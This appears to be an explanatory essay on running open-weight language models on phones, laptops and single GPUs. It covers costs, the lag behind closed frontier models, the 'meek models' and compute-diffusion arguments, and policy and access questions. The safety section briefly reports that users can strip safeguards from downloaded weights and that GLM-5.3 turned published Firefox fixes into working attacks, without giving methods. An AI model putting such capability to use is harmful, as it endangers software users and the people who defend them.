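The phone figures come from Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog about running models at home. According to Tunguz, a slightly larger version, Gemma 4 E4B, runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, which came out 23 months earlier. His comparison uses HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare on other kinds of work.

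Laptops with plenty of memory can run larger models. Edge0 (2026), which develops models for personal computers, reports that its 145-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop at over 80 tokens per second and uses at most 29 GB of memory. That is only 1.6 bits per parameter, so the software must either round the weights very coarsely or leave some of them on disk. Outsiders need to check Edge0's comparisons with cloud models.

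Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger model, Muse Spark, for use on consumer hardware, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026). Notebookcheck describes two compressed versions. One fits a GPU with 32 GB of memory and loses 0.2% of accuracy on average across 15 benchmarks, while the other fits 24 GB and loses 1%. A used RTX 3090 with 24 GB costs about $800, and a new RTX 5090 with 32 GB cost under $2,500 in August 2025.

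The model's speed depends heavily on the software. Meta measured 75 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, or 233 with speculative decoding. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a similar 236 for one user, and 1,452 in total when the card serves many requests at once. But AtomicChat's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* reports only 40 without speculative decoding and 72 with it on the same type of card. In that test, the large model accepted 18% of the guessed tokens, so speculative decoding helped much less. On an Apple laptop with an M5 Max chip, Meta measured 27 tokens per second, or 50 with speculative decoding.

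At 8 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 is too large for eight H100s but takes up only about half the memory of eight B200s. The speed in the table is an estimate based on DeepSeek's R1, which has nearly the same shape and ran at 40 to 70 tokens per second per user in SemiAnalysis' benchmark on H100s. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave it 51 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That was seven points higher than any other open-weight model's score in June 2026. Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in September.

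The largest model in the table, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3. A Hugging Face user reports that its weights fit on eight B300s, which would leave about 740 GB for caches, so even a model this large can run on one current server. But Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators for a real service, according to the cloud company Northflank.

### When owning the hardware pays

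Like the servers compared earlier, a gaming GPU costs more per token when it is mostly idle. Suppose someone buys an RTX 5090 for $2,500, keeps it for three years and generates 50 replies a day of 1,000 tokens each. That comes to about 55 million tokens, so the card alone costs about $46 per million. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, a much stronger model than the card can run, or about $240 for the same number of tokens.

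At that price, the owner would recover the cost of the card only by generating about 520,000 tokens a day. This takes 37 minutes of continuous generation at LMSYS's speed for one user. A person would read far fewer tokens than that in a day, but an agent that works all day could easily generate them. A small firm that kept the card busy with many requests at once would pay about 2 cents per million tokens, plus electricity. Light users, then, rarely save money by owning a GPU, but they gain privacy, independence from a provider and the ability to work without an internet connection.

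### How far gaming GPUs trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes before a single gaming GPU can run a model as good as the best in the world. The researchers first worked out the largest model that fits:

GPU memory = weights + KV cache + overhead

They assumed 4-bit weights, which take 0.54 bytes per parameter including scaling factors, and allowed about 6.6 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GB for overhead. This gave a limit of about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. They then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models under the limit and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average time gap between the lines.

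| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, exam-style questions | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' preferences between replies | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74%.

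The size limit depends on how much text the model must keep in memory. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to about 15 GB and, by the same formula, lower the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters. Newer designs with small caches avoid much of this problem. The method also leaves out models that keep some weights in ordinary memory, so it may slightly overstate the lag for users who can accept slower output.

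Epoch AI's 2026 updates cover open-weight models of every size, including those that need a server. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. The best models that fit on a gaming GPU are at least as far behind, and Intelligibberish found that the biggest gains of 2026 came in models too large for such a GPU.

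Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. To fit on the card, the model could have only about 40 billion parameters, compared with GLM-5.2's 744 billion. Under the densing law, the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every 3.5 months, so this reduction would take about 15 months. The forecast is reasonable for benchmark scores, but less so for knowledge of obscure facts, which has not followed that trend.

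### Do equal scores mean equal ability?

Epoch AI warned that developers of small open-weight models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The largest lag in its table, on LM Arena, supports this, because developers can prepare a model more easily for a fixed set of science questions than for whatever LM Arena's users ask. However, small models were also improving faster than the frontier on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

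Stronger evidence came in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index, so that 60% of the index now relies on questions or answers that developers can't see. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. When Muse Glimmer was released in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 35, level with Kimi K2.5, a model 33 times its size. Its score is now 6 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Glimmer*).

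Tuning is unlikely to explain all of this, because the new tests are also harder. One of them measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change to the code. A small model may have done well on the old questions without being tuned for them and still be unable to finish such a job. Whichever explanation is right, that model would not meet the needs of a buyer with that kind of work.

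Cybersecurity tests show a similar pattern. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only a closed model from seven months earlier. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed US models in cybersecurity.

Models have nonetheless become better at practical work. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's R1 got little economic use despite its famous benchmark results, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many real coding tasks.

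A model can also reach a high score by generating many more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model that scores 18 points higher than its predecessor but costs almost six times as much and uses about four times as many output tokens, roughly 150,000 per task. Generating that many would take 33 minutes on a gaming GPU that runs at 75 tokens per second. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needs about 31,000 tokens per task at its medium setting.

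### The "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argued in 2025 that the gap would nevertheless close. By "meek" models they mean those that someone trains or runs on a small, fixed budget. Their argument starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that extra training compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. They use this version of the rule:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

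Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and C is its training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute can push the loss below 1.7, because human writing is never fully predictable.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000. Each year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. One developer keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Their equations give these results:

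| Years since the start | Larger developer's budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The larger developer's lead peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, even though its budget keeps growing. By then the larger developer is close to the limit of 1.7, while the smaller one is still catching up.

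The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of given ability falls ninefold a year, the slowest of Epoch AI's rates from 2025. Under that assumption, a fixed budget buys a model effectively nine times as large each year, until the user can afford the best one available. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, partly because the leading models had few questions left to get right.

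A small difference in loss can also matter more than it seems. On a five-step job, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes 33% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes only 17%. Gundlach and colleagues found that the large developer's lead lasts longer when tasks have more steps. They also exclude two important cases from their conclusion. The first is models that learn by practising on problems, which may not reach the same ceiling because they aren't limited to imitating human text. The second is direct competition, such as a game, where a slight advantage can decide who wins every time.

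Both exceptions have become central since 2025, because reasoning models and agents learn largely through practice, and cybersecurity is a contest between attackers and defenders. The argument is therefore convincing for tasks that can only be done so well, such as translating a letter, but much weaker for the newest abilities.

### Wider access and a lasting lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The performance effect is that everyone can get better performance for the same money, including those who already spend the most.

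Suppose that training a model with some new ability costs $100 million, and that training efficiency improves tenfold every two years. A company with $10 million can train such a model after two years, and a university with $1 million can do so after four. By then, a developer that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. More organizations can now train a model with the original ability, but the largest spender can still train the most capable model and will probably discover the next new ability first.

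Pilz and colleagues studied the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to running models. A lower price per token lets a student run last year's best model and lets a large company run thousands of agents at once. Leading AI companies also rarely keep their computing budgets fixed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much.

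The two papers agree that access widens but differ on whether the leader's advantage continues to matter. Pilz and colleagues accept that this advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps. But in trading or law, a developer may profit greatly from being only slightly better than its rivals.

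The evidence from 2026 fits Pilz and colleagues' view better. Closed models have stayed ahead, though AISI found that their lead in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Capabilities can still change a lot in that time. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen.

### Consequences for safety policy

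OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, noting that a company can cut off customers who misuse its API but can't take back published weights. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 soon after its release, and each downloaded copy can be copied again. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

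Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each, a small sum for a criminal group.

Defenders can use the same models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, replies that attackers can change tactics within a week, which is faster than hospitals can adapt. The article adds that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open-weight ones.

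Rules that target large computing facilities can miss small but capable models. The United States and the European Union have focused on models trained with more than 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP respectively. By the 6N rule, a developer could train a 30-billion-parameter model on 56 trillion tokens, almost four times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3, before reaching even the lower threshold. Distillation from a larger model makes the threshold even easier to avoid. Once the weights are public, people can run the model without a datacenter. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that new abilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

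Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments must either monitor far more systems or regulate something other than compute, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs. They also describe a "governance window", the period in which only a few organisations have a given ability and regulators can concentrate on them. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make use of that period, with large developers testing new models for dangerous abilities and sharing the results so that others can build defences before the abilities spread. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defence. In those cases they favour restricting the spread of the abilities.

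Long reasoning partly restores the importance of money and large facilities. Toby Ord, who argued that it makes recent progress expensive to use, has also considered its effects on governance. If the best results require a great deal of computing for every answer, publishing or stealing a model's weights gives away less, because whoever holds them still has to pay for each run. Long reasoning also weakens rules based on training compute, since a model below the limit can become more capable when its user spends more on running it. The Firefox result shows that running costs offer limited protection, because they can prevent someone from launching a million agents but not from carrying out a single $1,000 attack.

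### Countries and universities

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. People in other countries who want the strongest model must therefore buy tokens from an American company and accept its terms.

China leads in open-weight models. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 when Artificial Analysis tested it in November 2026, which made it the best open-weight model from outside China once its developer released the weights. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 46. A government that wants to run a leading model on its own machines, without relying on an American provider, currently has to choose a Chinese one. It can at least keep using a downloaded copy if relations with China get worse.

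Hardware remains a barrier too. Epoch AI writes that models which run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people, but its study assumed a top gaming GPU. Notebookcheck points out that a mid-range card with 12 GB has too little memory for Muse Glimmer. Renting eight B300 GPUs for a year costs about $670,000 at Nebius's October price, and a university in a poor country pays the same price despite its smaller budget.

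Suppose a university research group has $50,000 a year for computing. It could spend the money in one of these ways:

| Purchase | What $50,000 buys |
|---|---|
| Output tokens from GLM-5.2 | 11 billion |
| RTX 5090 cards at the 2025 price, without computers | 20 |
| Rent of eight B300s | 27 days |
| Training on rented H100s at half their rated speed | A sixteenth of GPT-3's training compute |

At its current rate, Anthropic spends the same amount in about 40 seconds. The group can still do a lot with 11 billion tokens, such as testing how a model behaves across millions of short prompts. It can also study the internal workings of Muse Glimmer on a single card. But it can't buy that kind of access to the strongest closed models at any token price, because their developers don't release the weights.
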